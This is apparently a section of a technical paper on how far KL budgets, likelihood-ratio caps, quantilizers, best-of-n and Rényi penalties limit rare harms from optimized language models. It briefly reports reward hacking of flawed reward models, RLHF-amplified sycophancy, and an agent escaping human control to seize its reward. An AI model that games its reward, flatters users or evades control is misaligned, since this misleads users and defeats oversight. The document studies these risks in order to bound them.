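The shift also helps little at 10 nats, where the harm rate is 39%. At budgets of that size, even a tiny fraction of the divergence can make a rare harm much more likely. Suppose a system has diverged from its base by 10 nats, and 99.9% of this went into harmless changes of style. The remaining 0.01 nats is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to 0.16%.

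*Sparse but Critical* reports that, in a model trained on mathematics, reinforcement learning rarely promoted tokens that were very unlikely under the base model. This is some evidence that training avoids rare tokens, but a rare reply can consist entirely of common ones. A reply of twenty tokens, each with a base probability of one half, occurs about once in a million samples from the base model.

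The worst case is a fair assumption when the reward model overrates some rare harmful outputs. If harm is unrelated to reward, optimization does not tend to use the divergence budget to increase harm, and the ceiling is far too pessimistic. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small exact model in which a flawed reward favours two rare, low-quality outputs. As optimization gets stronger, the true reward first rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. When the system instead selects the highest-scoring of more and more samples, it chooses one of the two bad outputs almost every time, and the true reward approaches 0.10. With a more restricted way of adjusting the system, the true reward ended at 0.60.

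The assumption is also fair when harm is a means to reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure the maximum reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting the reward itself. Such an agent would try to cause the harmful event in order to get its reward, and it would have good reason to spend its whole KL budget on doing so.

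## Assumptions on the likelihood ratio that strengthen the guarantee

In the worst cases above, Q makes rare harmful outputs thousands of times as likely as they are under P, at little cost in KL divergence. A developer who can limit the increase itself gets a much stronger guarantee. Write L(y) = Q(y)/P(y) for the likelihood ratio of an output. Then

q = Σ Q(y) = Σ P(y) · L(y), summing over the outputs in H.

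Dividing by p shows that q/p is the average likelihood ratio of the harmful outputs, weighted by how often P produces them. This average is 6 for the leaked address in the help-desk example. The same substitution works for harm scores, where E_Q[h] = E_P[L · h]. Assuming that L is small on H therefore limits harm, and the strongest such assumption is that L is small everywhere.

### A cap on every ratio

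Suppose that no output is more than e^D times as likely under Q as under P. The smallest such D is the max-divergence of Q from P, the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. Replacing every L(y) in the sum by e^D gives

q ≤ e^D · p.

With D = 1, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to at most about 2.7 in a million, whereas a KL budget of 1 nat allows it to reach 9.5%. The bound e^D · p is proportional to the base rate p, so a one-in-a-trillion harm can reach at most about 2.7 in a trillion. The bound is exact as long as it is at most 1, because Q can multiply the probability of every harmful output by e^D and scale down the rest.

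The same rule applies to expected harm. For any nonnegative score h, E_Q[h] ≤ e^D · E_P[h], however heavy the tail of h. In the help-desk example, the largest ratio is 6 and expected harm under P is 1.2, so expected harm under Q is at most 7.2. The actual figure was 6.4. A KL budget places no limit on expected harm for the power-law harm with mean 2 under P, but capping the ratio at 16 limits the mean under Q to 32. The exact limit is 8, the average of the worst sixteenth of the base system's outcomes.

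The cap also applies to outcomes, provided that each output y leads to outcome z with the same probability W(z|y) under both distributions. Each term of Q_out(z) = Σ Q(y) · W(z|y) is then at most e^D times the matching term of P_out(z), so no outcome becomes more than e^D times as likely.

Such a cap has to follow from how the system selects outputs. Testing cannot establish it, because the output with the largest ratio may not appear in the sample.

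### Quantilizers

One selection rule with a built-in cap is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f, using the probabilities of a base distribution such as the actions a person might take. So

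Q(y) = P(y)/f for outputs in the top fraction, and Q(y) = 0 for all others.

A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction f of the base distribution has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/f, so its expected cost is at most 1/f times that of the base distribution. This factor is at most 10 for the top 10% and at most 100 for the top 1%. The bound holds for every nonnegative cost function, including ones nobody specified.

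Every output of a quantilizer has likelihood ratio 1/f relative to the base distribution, so the quantilizer's KL divergence is log(1/f), or 4.6 nats for f = 0.01. If a developer knows only the KL divergence, the best upper bound on the probability of a harm that is one in a million under the base distribution is 38%. Knowing that the likelihood ratio never exceeds 100 lowers the bound to 0.01%.

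Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal. Among all distributions whose expected cost is at most 1/f times that of P for every non-negative cost, none has higher expected utility than the quantilizer. The proof is short. Take a cost that is 1 for a single output and 0 for all others. The condition then requires Q(y) ≤ P(y)/f for that output, and since the cost was arbitrary, the same limit applies to every output. To get the highest utility under these limits, give the best output as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and continue until the probabilities add up to 1. This process fills exactly the top fraction f of P. (If several outputs tie at the boundary, the quantilizer includes just enough of their probability.)

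One objection to systems that merely aim for a good enough result is that they could get one by building a second system that maximizes without restraint. A quantilizer can also avoid this problem if people rarely build such systems, because the base distribution then gives that action little probability and the quantilizer can multiply it by at most 1/f.

Ranking every possible output is impossible in practice, but sampling gives the same cap. The procedure draws n outputs from P, keeps the m with the highest reward, and returns one of those m at random. Each draw equals a given output y with probability P(y), and the procedure then returns that draw with probability at most 1/m. Summing over the n draws shows that the probability of returning y satisfies Q(y) ≤ (n/m) · P(y). Drawing 1,000 outputs and choosing at random among the best 10 therefore gives a cap of 100, the same as the ideal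 quantilizer with f = 0.01.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n is this procedure with m = 1, so its cap is n. The harm bound also follows directly, because best-of-n can return a harmful output only if at least one of its n draws is harmful, which has probability at most n · p. This bound holds for any reward model, even one that ranks every harmful output above every harmless one.

With n = 16 and a base rate of one in a million, the probability of harm is at most 0.000016. The KL divergence of best-of-16 is at most 1.84 nats, and a developer who used only that figure would get a ceiling of about 0.165, about 10,000 times higher.

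The bound is useful only while n · p is small. In the simulation by Wachi and colleagues, one in 40 of the outputs that passed the filter was unsafe, so n · p reaches 1 and the bound becomes vacuous once 40 candidates survive the filter. After 8,192 draws, 99.96% of returned outputs were unsafe. For a harm with a base rate of one in a million, the bound after the same 8,192 draws would be 0.8%.

The cap of n on the likelihood ratio depends on drawing candidates from P. A search that edits its best candidates and scores them again can reach outputs that P would almost never produce. A developer may also train a model to reproduce best-of-n outputs, to avoid sampling n candidates each time, but the training doesn't guarantee that the new model's ratios stay below n.

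### Ratios that are rarely large

A system trained by reinforcement learning usually has no cap that anyone can prove. A weaker assumption is that its ratios are rarely large. For any threshold t,

q ≤ e^t · p + Q(log L > t).

The proof splits the harmful outputs into those with a log-ratio of at most t and those with a higher one. The first group has total probability at most e^t · p under Q, by the argument for the cap. The second group's probability under Q is at most that of all outputs with log-ratios above t.

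A KL budget limits the second term only weakly. The positive log-ratios add to the KL divergence and the negative ones subtract from it, but the subtraction is small. An output with L below 1 contributes P(y) · L log L, and since −x log x is never more than 1/e, all of these outputs together subtract at most 1/e, or 0.37 nats. The average of the positive part is therefore at most K + 1/e. If the log-ratio exceeds t with probability a, that average is at least a · t. Hence

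Q(log L > t) ≤ (K + 1/e)/t.

For K = 1 nat and a base rate of one in a million, the best threshold is t ≈ 9.5 nats. The first term is then 1.3% and the second 14.4%, for a ceiling of 15.7%. This is necessarily looser than the exact ceiling of 9.5%, because the calculation uses no information beyond the KL budget. Reducing the second term to one in a million would require t ≈ 1.4 million nats, but the first term reaches 1 at t ≈ 13.8 nats, which makes the bound vacuous.

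A developer can eliminate the second term by checking each output before release. For a language model that generates text directly, both Q(y) and P(y) are easy to compute. If the log-ratio of a finished reply is above t, the system discards the reply and sends a fresh one from the base model. If it discards a share a of replies, the likelihood ratio between the distribution of sent replies and the base model never exceeds e^t + a. With t = 3, the cap is at most 21.1, so a harm with probability one in a million under the base model stays below 22 in a million however the model was trained. The check doesn't require a definition of harm, but it requires the complete reply, so the system can't show text to the user as it generates it.

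### Bounds on copied text

Researchers have used these bounds most for copyright, where the harmful event is an output very similar to a protected work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call a model k-near access-free if, for every potentially copyrighted work, its output distribution diverges by at most k bits from that of a model trained without the work. If the divergence is max-divergence, the probability that the model outputs something similar to the work is at most 2^k times the probability under the model trained without it.

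The definition leaves the choice of divergence open. Windows on Theory's *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), a blog post about the paper, explains why the measure should compare distributions. A change that takes only a few bits to describe can alter most of an image's pixels, so counting changed pixels is a poor test of similarity.

To prove copyright infringement, a plaintiff has to show both access to the work and substantial similarity. For a novel, a good base distribution is therefore a model that never saw it. Such a model will almost never reproduce a page of the novel, so we know the rate is tiny without measuring it.

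Training a separate model without each work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues train two models on separate halves of the data. If each work is in only one half, one of the two models has never seen it. To cap the ratio, the combined model can give each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities and then normalize. If the smaller probabilities add up to 0.25, normalizing multiplies them by 4, so no output is more than 4 times as likely as under either model, including the one that never saw the work. A page that only one model has memorized stays very unlikely, because the other model gives it negligible probability. The experiments in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, with language and image models, found no significant loss of quality.

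*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to existing language models. It pairs a strong "risky" model, whose training data may include copyrighted books, with a small "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the method computes a weighted geometric mean of the two models' next-token distributions. It chooses the weights to keep the resulting distribution as close as possible to the risky model's while limiting its KL divergence from the safe model's to a per-token budget. By the chain rule, the token budgets add up to the budget for the whole text, so an allowance of k nats per token gives a total of 200k nats for texts of up to 200 tokens.

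Two refinements control when the method can spend this budget. When the two models nearly agree on a token, the method uses little of that token's allowance and saves the rest for later. It also reduces the budget at the start if the prompt looks memorized, because copying tends to begin early in a text. To judge whether the prompt looks memorized, it computes the log-ratio of the risky model's probability to the other model's for each word of the prompt and averages the five largest.

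The researchers tested the method on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and measured copying with six overlap scores. One pair combined the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with TinyComma, a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters that they trained themselves. Among the settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model, the best scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.0 for the safe model alone. On a separate set of biographies, at best 53% of the factual claims were supported, against 9% for the safe model. The strongest competing method reached 3.77 for fluency and 44% for supported claims. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the large model alone, and results for five other pairs of models were similar.

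Suppose that the safe model gives each token of an unseen novel a probability of e^(−3) on average. It then copies the first 50 tokens with probability e^(−150), and the method allows at most 50k nats of KL divergence over those tokens. For k = 1, the logarithmic form of the event ceiling gives (50 + 0.69)/150, or about 34%. For k ≥ 3, the ceiling is vacuous. He and colleagues tried values of k from 0.1 to 20, so at many of their settings any reduction in copying comes from the mixing itself and not from the formal guarantee. A limit of 50 nats on the total max-divergence would be much stronger, because it would keep the probability of the copy to at most e^(−100).

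He and colleagues also tested a version that limits max-divergence instead of KL. It gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that near access-free models can enable verbatim copying, and no choice of divergence in the definition fixes this weakness. The guarantee covers only a single prompt that does not depend on the training data, so it excludes a series of prompts and even one prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. For example, a user who asks for a book one sentence at a time gets a new budget with every request.

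Finding out how small k is for a given model is also a problem. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, by Chen, Kairouz and colleagues, estimates k by random sampling. It also compares these methods with differential privacy, a stricter requirement that limits how much any one training example can affect the trained model. Sampling works reasonably well for an average such as KL but can miss the rare outputs that determine a maximum.

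### Limits on the powers of the ratio

Between a KL budget and a cap on every ratio lie limits on the average of a power of the ratio. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(Q‖P) = log E_P[L^α] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α never decreases as α grows, and it tends to the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and to the max-divergence as α goes to infinity. For order 2 it is log E_P[L²]. In the help-desk example, the KL divergence is 0.21 nats, the divergence of order 2 is 0.45 nats and the max-divergence is 1.79 nats.

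The bound for order 2 follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Let 1_H equal 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for others, so that q = E_P[L · 1_H]. The average square of 1_H is p, which gives

q ≤ √(E_P[L²]) · √p = e^(D/2) · √p, where D is the divergence of order 2.

For other orders, Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

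q ≤ (e^D · p)^((α−1)/α), where D is the divergence of order α.

The exponent (α−1)/α determines how much a low base rate reduces the ceiling. At order 2 it is ½, so a base rate 100 times lower reduces the ceiling tenfold. At high orders it approaches 1, and the formula approaches the one for a cap on the likelihood ratio. Near order 1 it approaches 0, which makes the formula useless, so the exact KL ceiling is better there. The table shows how many harmful outputs per million a limit of 1 nat allows.

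| Divergence limited to 1 nat | Base rate of 1 per million | Base rate of 0.001 per million |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 95,000 | 59,000 |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | 14,000 | 1,400 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1,600 | 52 |
| Rényi, order 4 | 67 | 0.38 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 9.8 | 0.020 |
| Max-divergence | 2.7 | 0.0027 |

For a one-in-a-million harm, the ceiling on its probability is 0.095 with KL, 0.0016 with order 2 and 0.0000027 with max-divergence. Even order 1.5 lowers the KL ceiling by a factor of nearly 7 at this base rate and more than 40 at the lower one.

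A limit of order 2 improves the tail bound too. Since the average of L under Q equals E_P[L²] = e^D, Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a value c with probability at most its average divided by c) gives

Q(log L > t) ≤ e^(D−t).

At t = 9.5 and a divergence of 1 nat, this is 0.02%, compared with the 14.4% that follows from 1 nat of KL.

For best-of-n, Zhang and colleagues bound the Rényi divergence of every order. For order 2, the bound is log(n²/(2n−1)), which is 2.11 nats when n = 16. With a base rate of one in a million, this gives a ceiling on harm of 0.29%. The KL divergence gives 16.5%, and the cap on the likelihood ratio gives 0.0016%, so the cap is the better choice for a developer who knows how a system selects its outputs.

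Limits on higher powers also restore a ceiling on expected harm when the tail is heavy. Hölder's inequality gives

E_Q[h] ≤ e^((α−1)D/α) · (E_P[h^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α).

The right order of Rényi divergence depends on the tail of the harm distribution. For the power law with mean 2, the average of h² is infinite, so order 2 gives no finite bound. Order 3 requires only the average of h^1.5, which is 4, and limiting the order-3 divergence to 1 nat bounds the expected harm at about 4.9.

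Checking a moment limit or a cap on samples is unreliable because the samples can miss rare outputs where L is very large. Suppose Q produces some output once in 100,000 times, and that output is a million times as likely under Q as under P. It alone adds 10 to the average of L under Q, so the divergence of order 2 is at least log 10, or about 2.3 nats. A sample of 10,000 outputs from Q would miss this output about 90% of the time.

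### Training with a Rényi penalty

Zhang and colleagues also study training under a limit on Rényi divergence, to address the unbounded rewards that a KL budget permits when rewards are heavy-tailed. They assume that the reward is sub-Weibull, meaning that the probability of a reward more than x from its average is at most 2 · exp(−(x/C)^θ), where C sets the scale. Normal tails have θ = 2 and exponential tails θ = 1. Values below 1 cover heavy tails such as those of the Weibull distribution, but not power laws, which are heavier still.

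Under this assumption, Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence D, of any order above 1, bounds the increase in average reward by an expression that grows as D^(1/θ). For θ = ½, the increase therefore grows at most as the square of the divergence. A fixed budget thus rules out an unlimited increase in average reward. But the constants are large: with θ = ½ and order 2, the bound is at least 8.9 · C even when D = 0, where the true increase is zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sharpness of the constants needs more work, and the theorem is more useful for showing that a ceiling exists than for computing one.

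Their formula for the optimal policy helps to explain why a Rényi limit behaves differently from KL. The optimum multiplies the base probability of each output by a factor proportional to

(r − c)^(1/(α−1)) if the reward r is above a threshold c, and by zero otherwise.

If the rewards of two outputs exceed the threshold by 1 and by 10, then with order 2 the factor for the better output is 10 times as large as the factor for the other. With order 10, it is only 1.3 times as large. An exponential tilt with β = 1 would make it about 8,100 times as large. As the order grows further, the factors for all outputs above the threshold approach the same value, and the optimum approaches a quantilizer.

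Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a penalty on Rényi divergence of orders 2 to 10, using the artificially heavy-tailed rewards described earlier. The scores from the stronger reward model, which had collapsed under the KL penalty, typically rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalties. The same pattern appeared when the policy learned to exploit a reward model that read raw token numbers, and in that case order 4 reduced the extreme rewards more than order 2 did.

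The comparison used a penalty weight of β = 1 for every order. Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL, so the same policy received a higher penalty under a higher order. Some of the added stability may come from a stronger penalty instead of a better kind of divergence. The experiments also measured quality with a second reward model and did not measure the rate of any harm.

### What the stronger limits cost

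For common behaviour, a stronger divergence doesn't require a larger budget. Making a 50% event certain by doubling the probability of every output in it takes log 2, or 0.69 nats, under KL, every Rényi order and max-divergence. So if a base model is already polite half the time, a developer who wants it to be polite more often can replace a KL budget with a cap on the likelihood ratio and lose little.

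A cap on the likelihood ratio is a disadvantage when useful outputs are rare. Suppose the base model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A cap of 16 limits the success rate to 1.6%, while a KL budget of 1.84 nats would allow 36%. The cap protects against rare harms by preventing all rare outputs from becoming common, including useful ones.

Selection also takes a lot of computation. To make a one-in-1,000 output nearly certain, a system must draw thousands of samples for each answer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, estimates that choosing the top thousandth of outputs provides only about 10 bits of optimization, a small benefit for that much computation. The post concludes that quantilizing is probably not competitive with training a larger model for longer.

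The base distribution has to be mild as well as safe on average. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose a human trader's typical investment has an expected loss of $100 and an expected gain of $110. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 may have an expected loss of $1,000, and the theorem does not guarantee that the gain also rises.

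A quantilizer's guarantee also weakens when it acts repeatedly, because likelihood ratios multiply across decisions. A system that quantilizes six decisions in a row with f = 0.1 can make a sequence of choices a million times as likely as under the base, so a one-in-a-million sequence can become certain. Likewise, the ten trading programs that all decided to sell each had a ratio of 2, and their joint ratio was 1,024. A developer can avoid this by sampling whole plans from the base and quantilizing once, which caps the ratio for the complete plan at 10. But the system then cannot adjust its later choices based on how earlier steps went.

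Small ratios compound much more slowly if they are limited in both directions. If each token of a 1,000-token reply has a probability under Q within a factor of e^0.01, about 1%, of its probability under P, the log-ratios add up to 10 in the worst case, and a harm with a one-in-a-million probability under P could have a probability of 2.2% under Q. That would require nearly every token to be more likely under Q than under P. But the average log-ratio per token under Q is at most 0.00005, because the tokens that Q makes less likely almost cancel those that it makes more likely. The total therefore averages at most 0.05, and by Hoeffding's inequality for sums of bounded terms it exceeds 1.8 with a probability of at most 0.0000003. The tail bound with t = 1.8 then limits the probability of harm under Q to about 6.4 in a million. Differential privacy uses the same argument to add up the effects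 of many small disclosures.

A system this close to its base can do little that the base does not. With a total KL divergence of 0.05 nats, the probability of a reply that the base gives half the time can rise to at most 66%. A 1% limit on every token would also rule out the few large changes that produced most of the accuracy gain in Meng and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

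## The exponentially tilted optimum compared with an arbitrary choice within the budget

The worst-case ceilings hold for every Q within the budget. Training with a KL penalty targets one particular Q, the exponentially tilted distribution. Its harm rate depends on the rewards given to harmful outputs, so a developer who knows something about those rewards can often prove a much tighter bound than the worst-case ceiling.

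### Deriving the optimum

Training with a KL penalty seeks the Q that maximizes E_Q[r] − β · KL(Q‖P). Define

Q\*(y) = P(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_P[exp(r/β)].

Z has to be finite, which rules out rewards with a heavy tail under P. The proof of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, with f = r/β, gives KL(Q‖Q\*) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[r]/β + log Z. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] − β · KL(Q‖P) = β log Z − β · KL(Q‖Q\*).

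The first term on the right is the same for every Q, and the second is zero only if Q = Q\*, so Q\* is the only maximizer. It also has the highest expected reward of any distribution whose KL divergence from P is no larger than its own, because a distribution with more reward and no more divergence would make the left side larger. A penalty and a budget therefore lead to the same family of distributions, and the developer only has to find the β for which the KL divergence of Q\* from P equals K.

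*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that weakening the penalty never reduces the divergence. Let t = 1/β be the strength of the tilt. The derivative of log Z in t is the average reward under Q\*, and the derivative of that average is the variance of the reward under Q\*. Since KL(Q\*‖P) = t · E_Q\*[r] − log Z, its derivative is t times the variance, which cannot be negative. The average reward therefore rises at a rate of β per nat of divergence. As β falls to zero, Q\* moves all its probability to the highest-reward outputs, whether or not they are harmful.

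The likelihood ratio Q\*(y)/P(y) depends only on the reward of y. If a harmful output and a harmless one have the same reward, Q\* therefore scales their probabilities by the same factor, whereas an arbitrary Q can make the harmful output more likely without changing the probability of the harmless one.

However, the tilted form alone does not rule out any Q that gives positive probability to the same outputs as P, because every such Q is the optimum for the reward β · log(Q/P). In the help-desk example, Q is the optimum at β = 1 if the rewards for replies A to D are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.48. Any protection therefore has to come from facts about the reward.

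### The harm rate of the optimum

Adding up Q\* over the harmful outputs gives

q\* = p · E_P[exp(r/β) given H] / E_P[exp(r/β)].

So tilting multiplies the harm rate by the average of exp(r/β) over the harmful outputs, divided by its average over all outputs. For the four help-desk replies, exp(r/β) is 1, 2, 4 and 12, and its average under P is 2. The reply that leaks the address has the value 12, so tilting makes it six times as likely.

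For any harm score h, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that

E_Q\*[h] − E_P[h] = Cov_P(h, exp(r/β)) / Z.

The proof starts from the average of h under Q\*, which is E_P[h · exp(r/β)]/Z. Since Z = E_P[exp(r/β)], subtracting E_P[h] gives the covariance of h and exp(r/β) under P, divided by Z. In the help-desk example, the covariance between the harm score and the exponentiated reward is 10.4 and Z is 2, so expected harm rises by 5.2, from 1.2 to 6.4.

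Three months earlier, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) had proved the same identity for any bounded measure of unwanted behaviour in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false belief. For a yes/no harm, their version is equivalent to saying that the odds of harm under Q\* are the odds under P times m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average exponentiated reward of the harmful outputs and m₀ is that of the harmless ones, so harm rises only if m₁ is larger than m₀.

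Harmful outputs can become more common under the tilt even if their average reward is lower than that of harmless outputs. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few harmful outputs with very high rewards can dominate m₁ once the tilt is strong. Suppose that harmless rewards are standard normal, and that harmful rewards are normal with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. If harm is rare, q\*/p is about exp(−t + 1.5t²). At β = 3, harm is 15% less common than under the base. At β = 1.5, where the divergence is 0.22 nats, harm is back at the base rate. At β = 0.5, where the divergence is 2 nats, it is 55 times the base rate. A developer who tested only at β = 3 would conclude that optimization makes the system safer.

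### When the rewards have a limited range

If all rewards lie within a range of width R, then exp(r/β) for any output is at most e^(R/β) times Z, and so

q\* ≤ e^(R/β) · p.

This caps every likelihood ratio, so it also bounds expected harm, however heavy the tail of the harm. Jensen's inequality gives a tighter bound. It implies that Z is at least the exponential of the average of r/β, so expected harm can rise by at most a factor of exp((highest reward among harmful outcomes − average reward)/β).

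With rewards between 0 and 1, the cap e^(R/β) is 2.7 at β = 1 but 22,026 at β = 0.1, and at β = 0.07 it no longer limits a one-in-a-million harm. Trained systems often use smaller weights. In the safety experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the runs with the largest gains used a penalty weight of 0.02 and raised the average reward by about 2. If that weight corresponds to β, R/β is at least about 100 and the cap is too large to be useful.

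The cap can also fail when an agent acts in a random environment. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, explains that the cap holds when the environment responds deterministically, as when a language model adds tokens to a text. The log-ratios of the individual choices then add up to the total reward divided by β, minus a constant. In a random environment, the agent can tilt only its own choices, not the outcomes, and each bad outcome gives it a reason to gamble again.

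Suppose an agent has three chances to take a risky action, which the base policy takes 1% of the time. The action succeeds half the time, earning a reward of 1 and ending the task. If the action fails or the agent doesn't take it, the agent moves on to its next chance. With β = 0.1, the optimal agent takes the risk with probability 41% at the first chance, 49% at the second and 60% at the third. If three attempts in one task cause a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe rises from one in four million under the base policy to 3% under the optimal one, a factor of about 119,000. The total reward never exceeds 1, so in a deterministic environment the factor could be at most e^{1/β} ≈ 22,026.

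For such environments, Liu proves a weaker relation. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and the agent looks H steps ahead, an event with probability q\* under the optimum has probability at least e^(−c₁H/β) · q\*^(1+c₂H/β) under the base, where c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. Solving for q\* gives a ceiling that shrinks as p raised to an exponent below 1, like the ceilings from a Rényi budget. Liu also shows that an exponent of this kind is unavoidable for some environments.

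### A budget of 2 nats and a one-in-a-million harm

Suppose the rewards of harmless outputs are standard normal under the base, harm has a base rate of one in a million, and the budget K is 2 nats. Tilting a standard normal moves its mean to 1/β, at a divergence of 1/(2β²), so β = 0.5 uses the whole budget. Z is then e², or about 7.4.

If every harmful output earns a reward of 3, its exponentiated reward is e⁶, and the harm rate rises by a factor of e⁴, about 55, to q\* = 0.000055. A reward of 3 is good but not exceptional, since about one harmless output in 740 earns more. Harmless outputs with a reward near 3 also become about 55 times as likely.

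If harmful outputs earn 10 instead, they take up so much of the budget that the calculation has to include them. A numerical search gives β ≈ 0.79 and q\* ≈ 0.12. About 1.3 of the 2 nats come from making harm more likely, and the other 0.7 from shifting toward better harmless outputs.

| Reward of harmful outputs | β | Harm rate of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00000014 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.000001 |
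| 3 | 0.50 | 0.000055 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0029 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 0.178 |

An arbitrary choice within the budget can have a harm rate as high as 0.179. The optimum's harm rate is about 3,000 times lower than this when the harmful reward is 3, but only a third lower when it is 10. The harm rate rises fastest once the harmful reward passes 4 or 5, because only one harmless output in a million earns more than 4.75. Above that level, making harmful outputs more likely takes the least divergence of any way to get a high reward, and the optimum uses much of its divergence on them.

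At a reward of 1, the harm rate stays at its base level. Shapira and colleagues use this balance to design a correction that subtracts β · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of each unwanted output whenever that number is positive. Of all the distributions in which the unwanted behaviour is no more common than under the base, the resulting optimum has the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected one. For a harmful reward of 3, the correction is 0.5 · log(e⁶/e²) = 2, which lowers the reward to 1. But the correction needs a detector that recognizes harmful outputs during training, and the system will be under pressure to exploit the detector's mistakes. A developer with a detector reliable enough for catastrophes would have much less need for a KL budget.

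### Predicting the change before training

The harm formula involves only the base distribution and the reward model, so a developer can estimate the effect of tilting before any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues sample outputs from the base distribution, score them, and replace the averages in the covariance formula with sample averages. The estimated gain in reward typically stabilized with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. A small β requires more samples, because a few high-reward ones then carry most of the weight.

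For a rare harm, the samples may contain no harmful output. With a base rate of one in a million, 10,000 samples have a 99% chance of containing none, and the estimate of q\* is then zero.

One alternative is to produce the unwanted outputs on purpose and score them, as Shapira and colleagues did for sycophancy. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

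These averages predicted the direction of change when the researchers applied best-of-n to another model's ordinary answers. As n grew, sycophancy became more common where agreement had the higher average and less common where correction did. The experiment supports the theory for a common fault and moderate optimization. However, instructed outputs may differ from those the base model would produce by itself, and an average of 64 scores contains little information about the extreme rewards that matter when β is small.

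### Best-of-n sampling matches the reward but not the harm

Best-of-n sampling has long appeared close to the tilted optimum. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves a form of this for texts in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum of local rewards. If n grows exponentially with text length, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by the length, tends to zero. But a bound on an event's probability depends on the total divergence, which may still be large for long texts.

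They also find that, for a single draw with continuous rewards, the two distributions are identical exactly when the reward has a maximum and its distance below that maximum is exponentially distributed with mean (n−1)β.

With normal rewards, best-of-n differs from the exponentially tilted optimum, and the difference matters far more for rare harm than for reward. At n = 19, best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most 2.0 nats. In the example with a one-in-a-million harm, when harmful outputs earn 3, the average reward is 1.84 for best-of-19 and 2.0 for the optimum. The harm rate of best-of-19 is at most 19 in a million for any reward model. If harmful outputs earn 10, the optimum's harm rate is about 6,000 times that bound.

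Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that it changes the rate of any behaviour H by n · Cov_P(1_H, U^(n−1)), where U is the share of base outputs whose reward is no higher than the given output's. U is never more than 1, so a reward of 1,000 has the same effect as a reward of 10 if either would be the highest. The exponential tilt uses the size of the reward, so one reward far above the rest can outweigh a very low base probability.

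### How close trained systems come to the optimum

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the optimum with best-of-n and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), both with a KL penalty. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model to give safe answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful answers, and a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. They estimated the optimum from 10,000 base samples per prompt, for penalty weights between 0.01 and 10, and tried 13 configurations of each algorithm on the safety task and 15 on the summarization task.

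| Largest gain in average reward | Safe answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated optimum | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n, n up to 10,000 | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n achieved about 99% of the optimum's gain on both tasks. GRPO achieved 77% and 73%, and PPO 75% and 55%. The best PPO run on summaries was so noisy that the researchers used a steadier one, with a gain of 0.187, for their main comparison. GRPO and PPO remained well below the optimum at every KL level they reached.

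Part of the agreement between best-of-n and the estimated optimum follows from how the optimum is estimated. Reweighting 10,000 samples cannot give a divergence above log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and the curve for the safety task ends at 9.14. Near that end, the estimated optimum puts almost all its weight on the best sample for each prompt, which is the sample best-of-n returns, so the agreement at lower divergences is more informative.

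These figures measure the learned reward, not harm. In the safety task, the reward model scored safety, so a higher reward suggests fewer unsafe answers, but it gives no information about kinds of harm that the reward model cannot detect.

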